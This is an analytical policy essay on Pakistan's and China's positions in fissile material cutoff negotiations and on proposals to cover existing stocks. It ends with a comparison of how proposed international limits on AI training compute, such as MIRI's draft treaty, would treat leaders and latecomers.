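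But Akram's offer seriously weakens the claim that Pakistan blocked talks because it could not safely enter them. In the same interview he said that the talks would be short, because the major powers already knew what they wanted, and would end in a treaty that did not cover existing stocks. A waiver would not have changed either of those things, or stopped India from diverting material if it was going to.

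Nayyar gave another reason for caution in a letter to *Arms Control Today*, "Pakistan's Conditions for an FMCT." He pointed out that Akram still wanted time to build up Pakistan's stock. Once it had a waiver, Pakistan might drag out the talks and then not sign. He also warned that stating what it wanted in return could lose Pakistan the quiet support of governments that wanted stocks covered for the sake of disarmament. The NSG did not grant a waiver, so the offer was never tested. By June 2014 Akram was again demanding that the mandate explicitly include stocks.

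### Why Pakistan keeps producing

Mian and Nayyar saw the search for parity with India as the core of Pakistan's position, but they gave the interests of the weapons establishment nearly as much weight. The army runs the nuclear complex even under elected governments. In February 2010 the prime minister visited Khushab and gave its engineers a month's extra pay, possibly to mark the completion of the second reactor. Refusing to negotiate also had few consequences for Pakistan. American officials visiting Islamabad wanted help against the Taliban, and the cutoff had not become a priority even though Admiral Mullen, the top US military officer, had made 14 trips by then.

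Krepon thought Pakistan's build-up came more from instinct than analysis. India's economy was pulling ahead, but Pakistan's generals could still produce warheads. He predicted that the country with the weaker economy would lose a nuclear competition. He has so far been wrong about fissile material for weapons, partly because India has not tried very hard to compete. His prediction may hold up better if India's breeder reactors succeed.

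Pakistan's behaviour since 2010 allows some of these explanations to be tested:

- If Pakistan had only wanted as much weapon material as India, it should have relaxed once it had more. On IPFM's figures it had more by 2014, the year in which it hardened its terms.
- If the managers had only wanted to finish the reactors under construction, the objection should have faded once they were running. All four are complete, and Pakistan still objects.
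- If Pakistan fears what India could make from its power-reactor and breeder plutonium, its persistence makes sense, because that potential has kept growing.
- If Pakistan wants nuclear weapons to offset a stronger Indian army, its persistence also makes sense, and no fissile material treaty would remove the reason.

Pakistan's objection is strongest when it is about India's potential to produce fissile material, and several of Pakistan's critics accept it in that form. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wrote in 2010 that Pakistan's concerns would probably persist while India's "production potential" was greater. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Pakistan rapidly increasing arsenal, still says no to FMCT* (2011) endorsed this. But the treaty would ban production. The only potential that a well-drafted cutoff might not remove lies in the reactor-grade plutonium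 India has already separated and the spent fuel it has yet to reprocess.

In 2011 Akram himself gave the other explanation, that Pakistan could not afford to race India "tank for tank, aircraft for aircraft" and that nuclear weapons were the most cost-effective substitute. India's defence budget for 2009–2010 was more than $35 billion, while Pakistan's was just over $4 billion. The expense of matching India's conventional forces is probably Pakistan's most durable motive, and it explains why Pakistan has kept producing after overtaking India in weapon material. The complaint about stocks is more useful in Geneva, because other governments share it.

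The Arms Control Association's 2011 editorial suggested a smaller step that would have tested how much Pakistan feared an Indian surge. India would promise not to increase its rate of production and would put more of its civil reactors under safeguards, while Pakistan could continue as before. In the formula, *i* would stay at about five or six, and India would give up the option of making 200 kilograms a year in its power reactors. If Pakistan had still refused to talk, the fear of a surge could not have been its main reason.

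India had little interest in limits aimed only at Pakistan. Akram complained that when Pakistan proposed talks on mutual restraint, Indian officials answered that their arsenal was not only for Pakistan, which he took as a reference to China.

### China's position

China has a stronger case than Pakistan that a cutoff would leave it behind. Its weapon plutonium would make about 580 warheads at 5 kilograms each, against 7,680 for the United States, and the United States is ahead however the material is counted. The argument that a halt protects the weaker state from a faster rival does not apply to China, because the United States has stopped producing. If China has stopped too, as most analysts believe, both *i* and *p* are zero and the gap in material is already frozen. A treaty would take away China's option to narrow it.

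China has been preparing facilities that could give it that option. Besides the reprocessing plants near Jinta, it had finished a plant there by November 2024 to make reactor fuel containing plutonium, according to IPFM. Its new fast reactors could make weapon-grade plutonium, but they run on Russian fuel, and Russia's supply terms bar military use of that plutonium. IPFM thinks China may switch to domestic fuel for later refueling, which could remove that restriction. According to IPFM, China has not reported its civil plutonium stock since declaring 40.9 kilograms in 2016.

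Even so, China would need a very long time to close the gap. At a hypothetical half a tonne of new weapon plutonium a year, it would take about 70 years to match the 38.4 tonnes the United States has. China is therefore unlikely to aim for parity in material. A more realistic aim is to have enough warheads for some to survive a first strike and get through missile defences. China, like Pakistan, has cited its rival's missile defences in the debate over the cutoff.

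China's record also counts against the claim that a permanent gap is intolerable. It apparently stopped producing fissile material for weapons by 1991, when it was far behind the United States and Russia, and accepted the gap for three decades. But no treaty bound it, so it could change its mind. According to Kristensen and Korda, China now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either country. If it wants warheads for most of them, it may need more plutonium. A cutoff signed in the 1990s would have held China to a stockpile it considered sufficient then but now seems to find too small.

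China has about four times as much weapon-grade plutonium as India, and a halt would preserve that lead. The Arms Control Association used this point in 2011 to argue that China should support a moratorium, since it could lead India to slow down. But India's reactor-grade plutonium complicates that calculation for Beijing, as it does for Islamabad. If all of it counted, India would have more than twice China's weapon plutonium in warhead-equivalents. China therefore has reasons both to want a cutoff and to avoid one, and it does not have to choose as long as Pakistan prevents negotiations.

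## Proposals to bring existing stocks into the treaty

Pakistan wants a treaty that also covers material made before it takes effect, and since 2014 it has explained in some detail how that would work. Its fullest explanation is *Elements of a Fissile Material Treaty (FMT)*, a working paper it gave the Conference on Disarmament on 24 August 2015. The paper's number is CD/2036, although the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Conference on Disarmament Archives* lists it as CD/2306. The scheme is much milder than Masood Khan's 2006 proposal to equalise all unsafeguarded stocks, because every state would keep all its warheads.

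### Pakistan's scheme, category by category

Pakistan sorts fissile material by its purpose and proposes a rule for each kind:

| Material | Existing stock | New production |
|---|---|---|
| In deployed warheads, or in warhead components in storage | Untouched | Banned |
| Meant for weapons but not yet in them, including strategic reserves | "Mutual & balanced reductions", regional or global | Banned |
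| From retired warheads, or in warheads awaiting dismantlement | Verification, to keep it out of weapons | Banned |
| Declared excess to weapons needs | Verification | Banned |
| For submarine reactors and other permitted military uses | Verification | Allowed under verification |
| For civil use | Verification | Allowed under verification |

Pakistan would leave the material in warheads to a Nuclear Weapons Convention, a proposed treaty to abolish nuclear weapons. The CD has never begun to negotiate this treaty.

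Under the rule on retired warheads, plutonium and HEU from a warhead taken out of service could go to power stations or naval reactors but never into another warhead. This would outlaw France's plan to make new warheads from dismantled ones. States would have to rebuild ageing warheads with material from the unassembled stock they were supposed to be reducing. UNIDIR's *A Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty* (2010), a collection of papers for negotiators, includes a looser rule. States could not reuse material they had declared excess, but they could recycle other plutonium from their weapons as long as they produced no new material.

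Pakistan's proposal for unassembled material had been stricter a year earlier. In June 2014 Zamir Akram proposed putting all of it under safeguards. The International Panel on Fissile Materials pointed out that this would leave states with no working stock and so freeze their arsenals. For states that refused, Akram proposed reductions instead, to "the lowest possible levels necessary for the safe maintenance of nuclear arsenals". By 2015 only the reductions remained, without that target. The working paper gives no figure, formula or timetable for the reductions, though they matter most to a state that fears its neighbour's reserve.

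Pakistan also wants the broadest possible definition of fissile material, including reactor-grade plutonium, neptunium and americium, and inspections of the whole nuclear fuel cycle. A new organisation would run the treaty through an executive council, which would have permanent seats for the "major stakeholders" and take every decision by consensus. The treaty would need ratification by every state that produces fissile material, would last for a limited time, and could be renewed only by consensus. These rules would in effect give Pakistan the same veto inside the treaty that it has at the CD.

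### A state with a reserve and a state without one

Suppose two states have 200 warheads each. One has put all its material into them, and the other has a reserve large enough for 800 more. Under a production-only treaty, the state with the reserve could build up to 1,000 warheads while its rival stayed at 200. Under Pakistan's scheme, if the reductions eliminated the reserve, both would stay at 200. But the "mutual" reductions would fall entirely on the state with the reserve, which would have a strong reason to refuse them.

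Now suppose the richer state had built all 1,000 warheads before the treaty took effect. It would have the same amount of material, but the scheme would not cover any of it, and its lead of 800 would be as permanent as under the treaty that Pakistan rejects. So the scheme would remove a lead only if the material were still in reserve.

This gives states an incentive to turn reserves into weapon components, which are exempt even in storage. A state would not need to build a missile or even a complete weapon. It would only have to shape its spare plutonium into weapon cores before the treaty took effect, and negotiation and ratification would give it years to do so. IPFM thought Pakistan might intend to keep its whole stock as components, in warheads or in storage. Exempting only components made before the talks began, which Pakistan does not propose, would remove the incentive, but inspectors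 would have to find out when a state had made each one.

### What "balanced" would mean for India and Pakistan

Independent analysts estimated that in 2014 Pakistan had 100 to 120 warheads and India 90 to 110, so the scheme, which left warheads alone and removed everything else, would have left the two roughly level. IPFM concluded that it would in effect give Pakistan the parity with India that it sought. Most of the material affected would have been India's, which included about 5 tonnes of separated reactor-grade plutonium, enough for 500 warheads, and a large stock of spent fuel waiting for reprocessing. Akram's 2014 list had a separate entry for spent fuel and reactor-grade plutonium from unsafeguarded reactors, which IPFM took to be aimed at India.

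The 2015 wording covers the same plutonium less openly. It counts material from an unsafeguarded plant as part of the weapon reserve unless the owner has designated it for civil or permitted military use. India would have to accept inspectors if it designated the plutonium as breeder fuel, and otherwise would have to negotiate reductions. This is clever because it would hold India to its own account of what the plutonium is for. Pakistan's preferred definition, the IAEA's "special fissionable material", also covers the plutonium in spent fuel.

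How much India would have to give up depends on the meaning of "balanced". On the 2025 estimates, Pakistan has enough material for about 174 warheads beyond the 170 it is thought to have built. India has little weapon-grade plutonium to spare, but its reactor-grade plutonium would make about 1,100 warheads. Here is what three possible rules would do to those reserves, in warhead-equivalents:

| Rule | Pakistan's reserve | India's reserve | India's lead |
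|---|---|---|---|
| No reductions | 174 | 1,100 | 926 |
| Each state gives up half | 87 | 550 | 463 |
| Each gives up 174 | 0 | 926 | 926 |
| Each may keep at most 174 | 174 | 174 | 0 |

Only the common ceiling fits Pakistan's demand that the reductions address "existing asymmetries". It is also the rule India would be least likely to accept, since India would make all the cuts.

Even if Pakistan's scheme succeeded completely, it would now help Pakistan less than it would have in 2014. Without their reserves, India would have about 190 warheads and Pakistan 170. Since 2014 Pakistan has added a great deal of material that, on these estimates, it has not put into warheads, and the scheme would remove that material.

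India would also object that regional reductions between India and Pakistan would leave out China's 620 or so warheads. Global reductions would not help much, because China seems to have little spare weapon plutonium to cut. Either way, India would give up the only large reserve it could use to catch up with China.

### Treaties that cover only surplus and civil material

Other designs cover only material that governments say they do not need for weapons or weapon reserves. Annette Schaper, a physicist at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, sets out the options in her chapter of the UNIDIR collection. At one extreme, the treaty would have no rules for existing material, and states could in theory use it to arm beyond their Cold War peak. At the other, it would phase out all the fissile material in weapons. She thought no delegation expected the whole CD to accept that option.

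A one-way rule falls between them: "Once civilian, forever civilian; once under safeguards, forever under safeguards." The rule would also cover any material a state had declared excess. Schaper thought these demands would be easy to meet.

The one-way rule would cover much of the world's separated plutonium. About 430 of the 570 tonnes are neither in weapons nor available for them, though some of that is already under safeguards. The rule would also make countries' promises legally binding. Russia may already have withdrawn its promise about the plutonium at Mayak, and the plutonium that the United States has declared unavailable for weapons would be enough for nearly 10,000 warheads.

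The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *A Fissile Material (Cut-Off) Treaty* (2009) turns this approach into a draft treaty. Before joining, each state would set aside whatever existing material it wanted to keep available for weapons. The rest, whether civil, declared excess or reserved for military reactors, could never be used in weapons and would come under some form of international monitoring. IPFM included old civil material partly because, if the treaty covered only new civil plutonium, states and inspectors would have to keep it separate from the old indefinitely.

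Two other provisions of the draft affect existing leads. A state that reduced its arsenal would have to declare the recovered material excess, so it could not keep that material in reserve for later. Further enrichment of existing HEU would count as production, so India could not enrich its submarine fuel from 30% to weapon grade.

The rule on recovered material would not have stopped France from expanding its arsenal. France went from about 540 warheads to 290. If the draft had been in force, France would have given up the plutonium from the 250 retired warheads, or 1.25 tonnes at 5 kilograms per warhead, and kept about 4.75 tonnes, enough for 950 warheads.

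South Africa, which had built and dismantled nuclear weapons, also argued in the mid-1990s that the treaty should cover existing stockpiles. The IAEA had verified that South Africa's declaration of its own stocks was complete. Its paper *The possible scope and requirements of the fissile material treaty (FMT)* (2002) was more cautious. South Africa still wanted the treaty to cover past production, but it thought full declarations by every nuclear-capable state would not be feasible and proposed starting with material declared excess. Jean du Preez, of the Monterey Institute of International Studies, summarised the paper in a presentation included in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *A Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty and its Verification* (2008).

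Du Preez suggested that each state enter its excess material in an opening inventory, to which it could add but from which it could never withdraw. States would not have to prove that their records of past production were complete. But each government would decide what counted as excess. By 2009 only Russia, Britain and the United States had declared any excess material, so at first the rule would have required nothing of France, China, India, Pakistan or Israel.

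The table below gives the largest arsenal that each of four states could build from its 2025 stocks under each treaty, assuming the usual amounts of material per warhead. It leaves out material that governments have already promised not to use. For the United States and France, it counts only plutonium.

| Treaty | United States | France | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on future production only | 7,680 | 1,200 | 1,246 | 344 |
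| Same ban, with excess and civil material also barred from weapons, if India calls its reactor-grade plutonium civil | 7,680 | 1,200 | about 190 | 344 |
| Pakistan's scheme, with reserves cut to zero | about 3,700 | about 290 | about 190 | about 170 |

On these figures, Pakistan would do better against India under the one-way rule, which would let it build 344 warheads, than under its own scheme, which would leave it with 170. India would have 190 in both cases. That is a strong reason for Pakistan to consider the compromise, though the compromise would do nothing about the American lead.

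But the result depends entirely on India's choice. Under the IPFM draft, India could set aside all 11 tonnes of its reactor-grade plutonium for possible use in weapons, and nothing in the draft's basic obligations would stop it from later using that stock for breeder fuel. India's maximum would then be 1,246, the same as under a production-only treaty. To prevent this, Pakistan would need an extra rule that plutonium from power reactors always counts as civil. That demand would be narrower than Pakistan's current one, and harder for India to reject while it insists that the plutonium is for electricity.

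### Leaving the stocks to a later agreement

Another way to avoid the deadlock is to split the treaty into stages. UNIDIR describes a framework treaty that would set out general principles and leave the details to later protocols. These could cover verification and unsettled questions of scope, such as naval fuel. Meanwhile, states could declare their stocks and, at the least, put material they no longer needed for weapons under safeguards.

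Bringing in existing stocks at a later stage might be technically easy. Pavel Podvig, a researcher at UNIDIR, explains in *Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty* (2016) that even a treaty with no rules on old stocks would need a system to track new material and ensure that nobody used it in weapons. That system could handle old material just as well. Any state could submit part of its existing stock to this system at any time, but could not take it back.

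But a framework treaty would not reduce existing leads when it took effect, and the states that were ahead would have little reason to agree to a second stage because they would already have the production ban they wanted. For Pakistan, this would repeat the bargain of the Shannon mandate, which let any state raise the question of stocks but did not require any state to address it.

One provision in Pakistan's working paper might help. Pakistan wants the treaty to expire after a fixed period unless all the parties agree to renew it, so that they can review what it has done for disarmament. If states had to renew the production ban after, say, ten years, those that wanted to keep it would have a reason to make progress on stocks before then. But India could also let the ban lapse, and its breeder reactors might be working by that time.

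Cuts by the largest powers might also change what India wants. In the same 2008 set of presentations, the researcher M. V. Ramana noted that Indians disagreed about how many weapons their country needed, with estimates from a dozen to several hundred. He thought global reductions in weapons and fissile material would strengthen those who wanted a smaller arsenal and an earlier end to production.

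### What the nuclear-armed states would accept

According to UNIDIR, the five NPT nuclear-weapon states and India have opposed covering existing stockpiles since the Shannon consultations. Two of the five have proposed draft treaties that leave those stockpiles out. Article I of the United States' *Draft Treaty on the Cessation of Production of Fissile Material* (2006) would bar a state from using fissile material in weapons only if the material was produced after the treaty took effect for that state. France's *Treaty Banning the Production of Fissile Material for Nuclear Weapons* (2015) has the same limit.

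The French draft differs from the American one mainly in its verification provisions. Each state would have to declare all its production plants, including those it had dismantled, so France would have to list Pierrelatte. According to the preamble, ending production would set "an overall quantitative limit on nuclear arsenals". For France, the limit set by plutonium alone would be about four times its present arsenal.

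The nuclear-weapon states have also generally preferred a treaty that leaves out civil stocks and material they have declared excess, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty FMCT Fact Sheet* (2023). This is less consistent than their refusal to cover weapons, because Russia, Britain and the United States had all described their declarations of excess material as irreversible. A treaty covering that material would only have required them to do what they had already promised. Their reluctance makes more sense if they want to be able to reverse those declarations.

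Ramana summed up India's position as "No inclusion of stockpiles". India also refuses a moratorium on production before a treaty exists, and insists that the treaty be non-discriminatory and internationally verifiable. It has a particular reason to resist any declaration of stocks, because it would have to say publicly whether its reactor-grade plutonium is civil or a weapon reserve.

Israel has even more to lose from declarations. UNIDIR recounts that Egypt and other Arab states wanted every state to declare all its weapon-usable material and open it to inspection, because Israel does not say whether it has nuclear weapons. Even declaring only its weapon material would end that policy.

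Non-nuclear states are more divided than Pakistan suggests when it claims the support of the "vast majority" of the CD. Many mainly want to keep civil and excess material out of weapons. During the May 2006 debate, one speaker left open whether the treaty should include stockpiles but wanted it to stop states from diverting non-weapon material to weapons and from transferring weapon stocks to one another, according to UN Geneva. South Africa wanted stocks covered but was willing to start negotiating without preconditions, according to Du Preez. He thought negotiators should settle the scope during the talks, which was the opposite of Pakistan's position.

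### Checking what a state made in the past

To verify that a state had cut its reserve from ten tonnes to five, inspectors would need a baseline, meaning an accurate account of everything the state had when the treaty took effect. Andreas Persbo, then head of the verification research centre VERTIC, thought past production in some nuclear-weapon states would make a baseline "near impossible" to establish. He concluded in his chapter for UNIDIR that there would be no meaningful way to monitor changes in a state's total stock, and recommended concentrating on new production.

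Part of the problem is measurement. In its chapter of the collection, IPFM explains that errors as small as 1% at a large modern reprocessing plant can hide material for tens of weapons, so the IAEA has to add cameras, seals and other checks. At Rokkasho, in Japan, IAEA inspectors checked the plant's design and installed their own instruments before concrete and radioactive contamination closed off parts of it. Inspectors can't do that at a military plant that closed in the 1980s. A 1% error in an account of Russia's 88 tonnes of weapon plutonium would be 880 kilograms, enough for 176 warheads, which is more than Pakistan's arsenal.

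Outside estimates are much less precise than that. In 2008, IPFM's estimate of Russia's HEU had a margin of error of 300 tonnes either way. The margin has since fallen to 120 tonnes, still enough for 4,800 warheads. Russia's own records must be better, but inspectors would need some way of checking them. South Africa's case shows that a complete check is possible when the programme is small, the weapons are gone and the government cooperates, but none of these conditions holds for the states that matter most to the treaty.

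Secrecy is also a problem. If warheads are exempt, as Pakistan proposes, inspectors would have to subtract the amount of material in warheads from a state's total, and states regard that amount as one of their most important secrets. A government could explain any missing material by saying it was in weapons.

In a joint study called the Trilateral Initiative, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked out how to verify plutonium in secret forms. Their method uses an "information barrier", which lets inspectors confirm that a sealed container holds more than an agreed amount of weapon-grade plutonium without learning the design of the object inside. Podvig considers the results strong evidence that a treaty could cover many kinds of existing material. The method lets inspectors check what a state presents to them, but it can't show that the state has no other containers, which inspectors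 would need to know to enforce a limit on reserves.

Voluntary submission is much easier to verify than a compulsory reduction. Podvig notes that a state handing over material voluntarily could first mix it with non-military material to hide its composition. Inspectors would only have to check that the material did not go back into weapons. If the treaty required the state to submit all its excess material, or a fixed amount, they would also have to check that it had done so.

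Leaving existing stocks out of the treaty does not avoid all these problems. A state with a large uncounted stock could secretly produce new plutonium and claim that it was old. UNIDIR calls this a major loophole, and Du Preez used it as an argument for covering stocks. Scientists can sometimes tell how old HEU is, because uranium-234 slowly decays into thorium-230, but this would help only if inspectors had access to the material. The main safeguard in a production-only treaty would be detecting secret plants.

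Pakistan insists that there is no "insurmountable technical barrier" and that the choice of verification is purely political. That is reasonable for current fuel cycles, which the IAEA already inspects in non-nuclear states. The cost would also be small by military standards. In the draft treaty, IPFM compares the $115 million that the IAEA spent on safeguards in 2007 with the roughly $52.8 billion that the United States spent on nuclear weapons and related programmes in 2008. But more spending would not recover lost production records, and Pakistan also wants every nuclear-weapon state to give a "full verifiable accounting" of material it cannot now account for.

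### Why a production freeze would have to come first

Including existing stocks would require Pakistan to disclose its own too. Michael Krepon argued, in a February 2012 article in the newspaper Dawn, that Pakistan would be loath to reveal its stocks, and that nobody in authority there would let foreign inspectors verify their location and size. In the 2008 IPFM presentations, Nayyar asked how Pakistan could have its stocks verified while keeping the size of its stockpile and the number of its weapons secret. The answer on his slide, in quotation marks, was "We will cross the bridge when we come to it". The 2015 working paper still does not answer that question. Pakistan's exemption for warheads and components would keep some of this information secret, but not the size of its reserve.

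Krepon's more important point was that, even if the treaty covered existing stocks, the first step would have to be verifying a freeze on production, which Pakistan resists. A baseline count of stocks would be out of date within weeks if Khushab and the enrichment plants kept running, and India could not be expected to reduce its reserve while Pakistan's was still growing by about 21 warhead-equivalents a year.

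Pakistan's position is still consistent, because it objects to a freeze that is never followed by reductions, and its working paper would ban future production on the same terms as everyone else's proposals. But reductions take a long time. Schaper expected the United States and Russia to need decades to dispose of their excess material, even though they had already agreed in principle to do it. While reductions were under way, Pakistan would face a production freeze with India's reserve still largely in place, much as under the treaty it has refused to negotiate.

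Krepon concluded that covering stocks would threaten Pakistan's deterrent more than the Shannon mandate would, and he has a good case on current estimates. A production-only treaty would leave Pakistan with enough material to double its arsenal. Under the treaty Pakistan asks for, inspectors would count that material and then begin to remove it.

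## What limits on AI computing would leave untouched

Pakistan says a production cutoff would lock in a lead. Whether a limit on AI computing would do the same depends largely on how high it is set. A limit above anything the leaders have done would leave latecomers room to catch up, while a lower one would bar them from repeating what the leaders have already done.

### Chips, clusters and trained models

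Modern AI systems are neural networks, mathematical functions with up to trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer processes enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts the weights until the system performs well. The finished weights, together called a model, are a file that the owner can store or delete. Answering a question with the model takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it, but a company with millions of users still needs many chips to run its models.

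Developers train and run models on specialised chips. Policy writers often measure these against Nvidia's H100, which can do about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) per second, and they describe other hardware in H100-equivalents. A cluster is a set of chips with connections fast enough to let them work on one job. The length of a training run follows from its size and the speed of the cluster:

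time = FLOP in the run ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that a run achieves. The examples below assume 50%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses the same figure and calls it slightly optimistic. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build AI far more capable than humans.

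### Three kinds of limit

A compute cap, meaning a legal limit on AI computing, can apply to the size of one training run, to the size of a cluster, or to the supply of new chips. In its simplest form, each would leave owners with the following:

| Limit | Chips | Trained models | Know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on one training run | Owners keep them and can buy more | Owners keep them, including any above the ceiling | Stays with the developers |
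| Ceiling on cluster size | Owners keep them but must divide clusters that are too large | Owners keep them | Stays with the developers |
| Halt on new chips | Owners keep them and nobody can add more | Owners keep them and can train larger ones | Stays with the developers |

No limit on hardware would take away what a developer's staff have learned about preparing data, designing networks and keeping thousands of chips working together for months. A ban on research would also leave them this know-how, but it would stop others from working it out for themselves.

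The table below gives the time that clusters of various sizes need to reach three ceilings from the published proposals.

| Cluster | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 231 days | 6.3 years | 634 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 23 days | 231 days | 63 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 2.3 days | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 231 days |

These times assume arithmetic on 16-bit numbers. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which would halve them.

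Suppose one company has 100,000 H100s, its rival has 10,000, and governments ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP. The larger company reaches the limit after 231 days and must stop there. The rival needs 6.3 years, or less if it buys more chips, which a limit on training runs allows. So the limit stops the larger company first and lets others approach the same run size. But in those 6.3 years the larger company could still train ten models at the limit while its rival trained one, or use the spare chips to serve more customers.

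A halt on new chips has nearly the opposite effect. It fixes the ratio at ten to one for as long as the chips last, but it doesn't limit the size of a run. After 231 days the larger company could have a model of 10^27 FLOP and its rival one of 10^26. After 6.3 years the figures would be 10^28 and 10^27. The rival eventually reaches every size the leader has passed, but takes ten times as long, and the gap in FLOP keeps growing.

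A ceiling on cluster size falls between these. If no cluster could exceed 10,000 H100s, both companies would take the same time to do a run of a given size, but the larger company could do ten runs at once.

This assumes that nobody has passed the ceiling before it takes effect. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took an estimated 5×10^26 FLOP to train, which is half of 10^27, 50 times 10^25 and 500 times 10^24. Under a ceiling of 10^24, a company with 1,000 H100s could match the training compute of any new model in 23 days, so rich and poor developers would be almost equal in new training. But xAI would still have Grok 4, and no latecomer could lawfully repeat a training run of that size.

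### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and allow smaller runs without permission. It would also require inspection of clusters and restrict research.

Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's 2026 *Summary* compares them to a well-funded university laboratory's cluster. States would have 120 days to find such clusters and move them into declared facilities. The largest data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, as long as they did only permitted work, such as running old models. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely. If inspectors could not tell what a set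 of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

So the draft's 16-chip threshold determines who faces inspection and does not limit how many chips anyone can own. Together with the ceiling on run size, it slows cheating. With 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

Owners could keep models trained before the treaty and continue using them. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. According to MIRI, about 30 had passed 10^25. The draft restricts only further training of pre-treaty models, which it counts as "post-training." It bans any such run above 10^23 FLOP, a five-thousandth of the computing used to train Grok 4.

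Scher and colleagues justify leaving old models in use on practical grounds. Developers have published the weights of many old models, so no government could stop people from running these, though it could stop large modifications. This is a good reason for leaving open models alone, and latecomers could use those models too, which softens the effect on them. The reason does not apply to the models that a few companies keep on their own servers, which give the leaders their lead. MIRI's draft cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below what the leaders already have, but that treaty made the naval powers scrap dozens of their largest warships, while the draft would not require anyone to delete a model.

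Existing models would also face less scrutiny than new ones. Before a training run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code and give officials access to its data. It could use only methods from an approved list, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present and agree in writing. Officials could then test the finished model. The draft's provision for tests covers only models trained or modified under the treaty, so it would not cover an unchanged Grok 4, which took about 50,000 times as much computing as the approval threshold. For unchanged older models, inspectors would check only that the chips were doing permitted work.

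This difference exists because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think that running existing models could do much to help anyone build superintelligence. They added that if it could, governments would have to control the running of models as well as training, which would need more intrusive checks. Developers have since released many more capable models, all of which would count as existing models when a treaty took effect.

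The United States and China would also be the first members of the agreement's executive council, which decides by consensus, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that adjusts the thresholds. A company in India or France would therefore need the consent of both countries for a run that is tiny by American or Chinese standards. A state that stayed outside the agreement would find it hard to buy AI chips, since members would normally refuse to sell them to non-members.

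### Why research limits matter to latecomers

A ceiling in FLOP would not hold back latecomers forever if methods kept improving. According to Scher and colleagues, the computing needed for a given level of ability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in about 5.7 years a training run of 10^24 FLOP would match one that uses 5×10^26 today. A latecomer with no access to the leader's models could then legally build an equivalent.

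MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research on better AI chips and on training methods that greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or cut the computing it needs. Members could not carry out, assist or share prohibited research. Scher and colleagues want these limits because they think better methods would eventually make home computers dangerous, and that nobody could monitor those acceptably. If they are right about the danger, slower progress is the purpose of the treaty. But the same rule would remove the latecomer's most promising way to catch up and forbid the leader to help.

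Other proposals get a similar result by lowering the limits over time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes that an expert panel regularly revise the limits, tightening them when a model reaches a known level of performance with less computing than before. If the panel did this accurately, the most capable model anyone could lawfully train would stay at about the same level however much methods improved, and models already above that level would stay ahead.

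Scher and colleagues set the ceiling at 10^24 partly to leave a margin for progress that the research ban fails to stop, and partly because nobody can predict the scale at which training becomes dangerous. A critic of MIRI could still call it needlessly low, since developers have completed runs hundreds of times larger without a catastrophe. The margin also disadvantages latecomers, because lowering the ceiling tenfold makes the gap between the largest existing models and the largest lawful new ones ten times wider.

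### The proposals with higher ceilings

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which include numerical limits. Those four are MIRI's proposal, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, the physicist Anthony Aguirre's proposal in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, and the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The table lists their terms.

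| Proposal | Training runs | Clusters and computing speed | Clusters already built | Models already trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Banned above 10^24 FLOP, monitored above 10^22 | Monitored above 16 H100-equivalents | Stay with owners, under inspection | Stay in use, but each further training run is limited to 10^23 FLOP |
| *A Narrow Path* | Banned above 10^27, licensed above 10^25 | Banned above 10^19 FLOP per second, licensed above 10^17 | Subject to the speed limits if these cover old clusters | Changes that increase ability need a licence |
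| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 limit on all computing behind a model's output, reporting above 10^25 | A model may run at up to 10^20 FLOP per second, with reporting above 10^18 | Stay with owners, with technical limits on use | May run if within both limits, under stricter liability and regulation |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 as a first ceiling | 10^20 FLOP per second as a trigger for scrutiny | Tracked in a registry, with limits on use | Controls mainly apply before training |

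The speed limit in *A Narrow Path* would hold developers back more than its run ceiling. The limit of 10^19 FLOP per second is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s. At 50% utilisation, a cluster of that size could complete about 1.6×10^26 FLOP in a year, a third of the estimate for Grok 4, so repeating Grok 4 would take more than three years. The ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would let a latecomer train a model with twice Grok 4's estimated compute, but that run would occupy the cluster for 6.3 years.

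The plan's effect on existing owners depends on whether the speed limit covers clusters that are already running. If it does, companies with larger clusters would have to divide them, and latecomers and leaders would train at the same speed. If it covers only new clusters, the leaders could keep training at speeds forbidden to everyone else, much like a cutoff that let a few states keep their reactors running. This choice would matter for a long time, because the plan is meant to solve the problem for at least 20 years.

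Aguirre's limit applies to a model's output, not to its training. Governments would forbid anyone to run a model if more than 10^27 FLOP had gone into it. Existing models above the limit would become unlawful to use, so early developers would get no privilege. Grok 4 is well below the limit and would be legal. Aguirre would have governments prohibit some systems, mainly superintelligence, but manage powerful general systems "which we already have" through regulation and legal liability.

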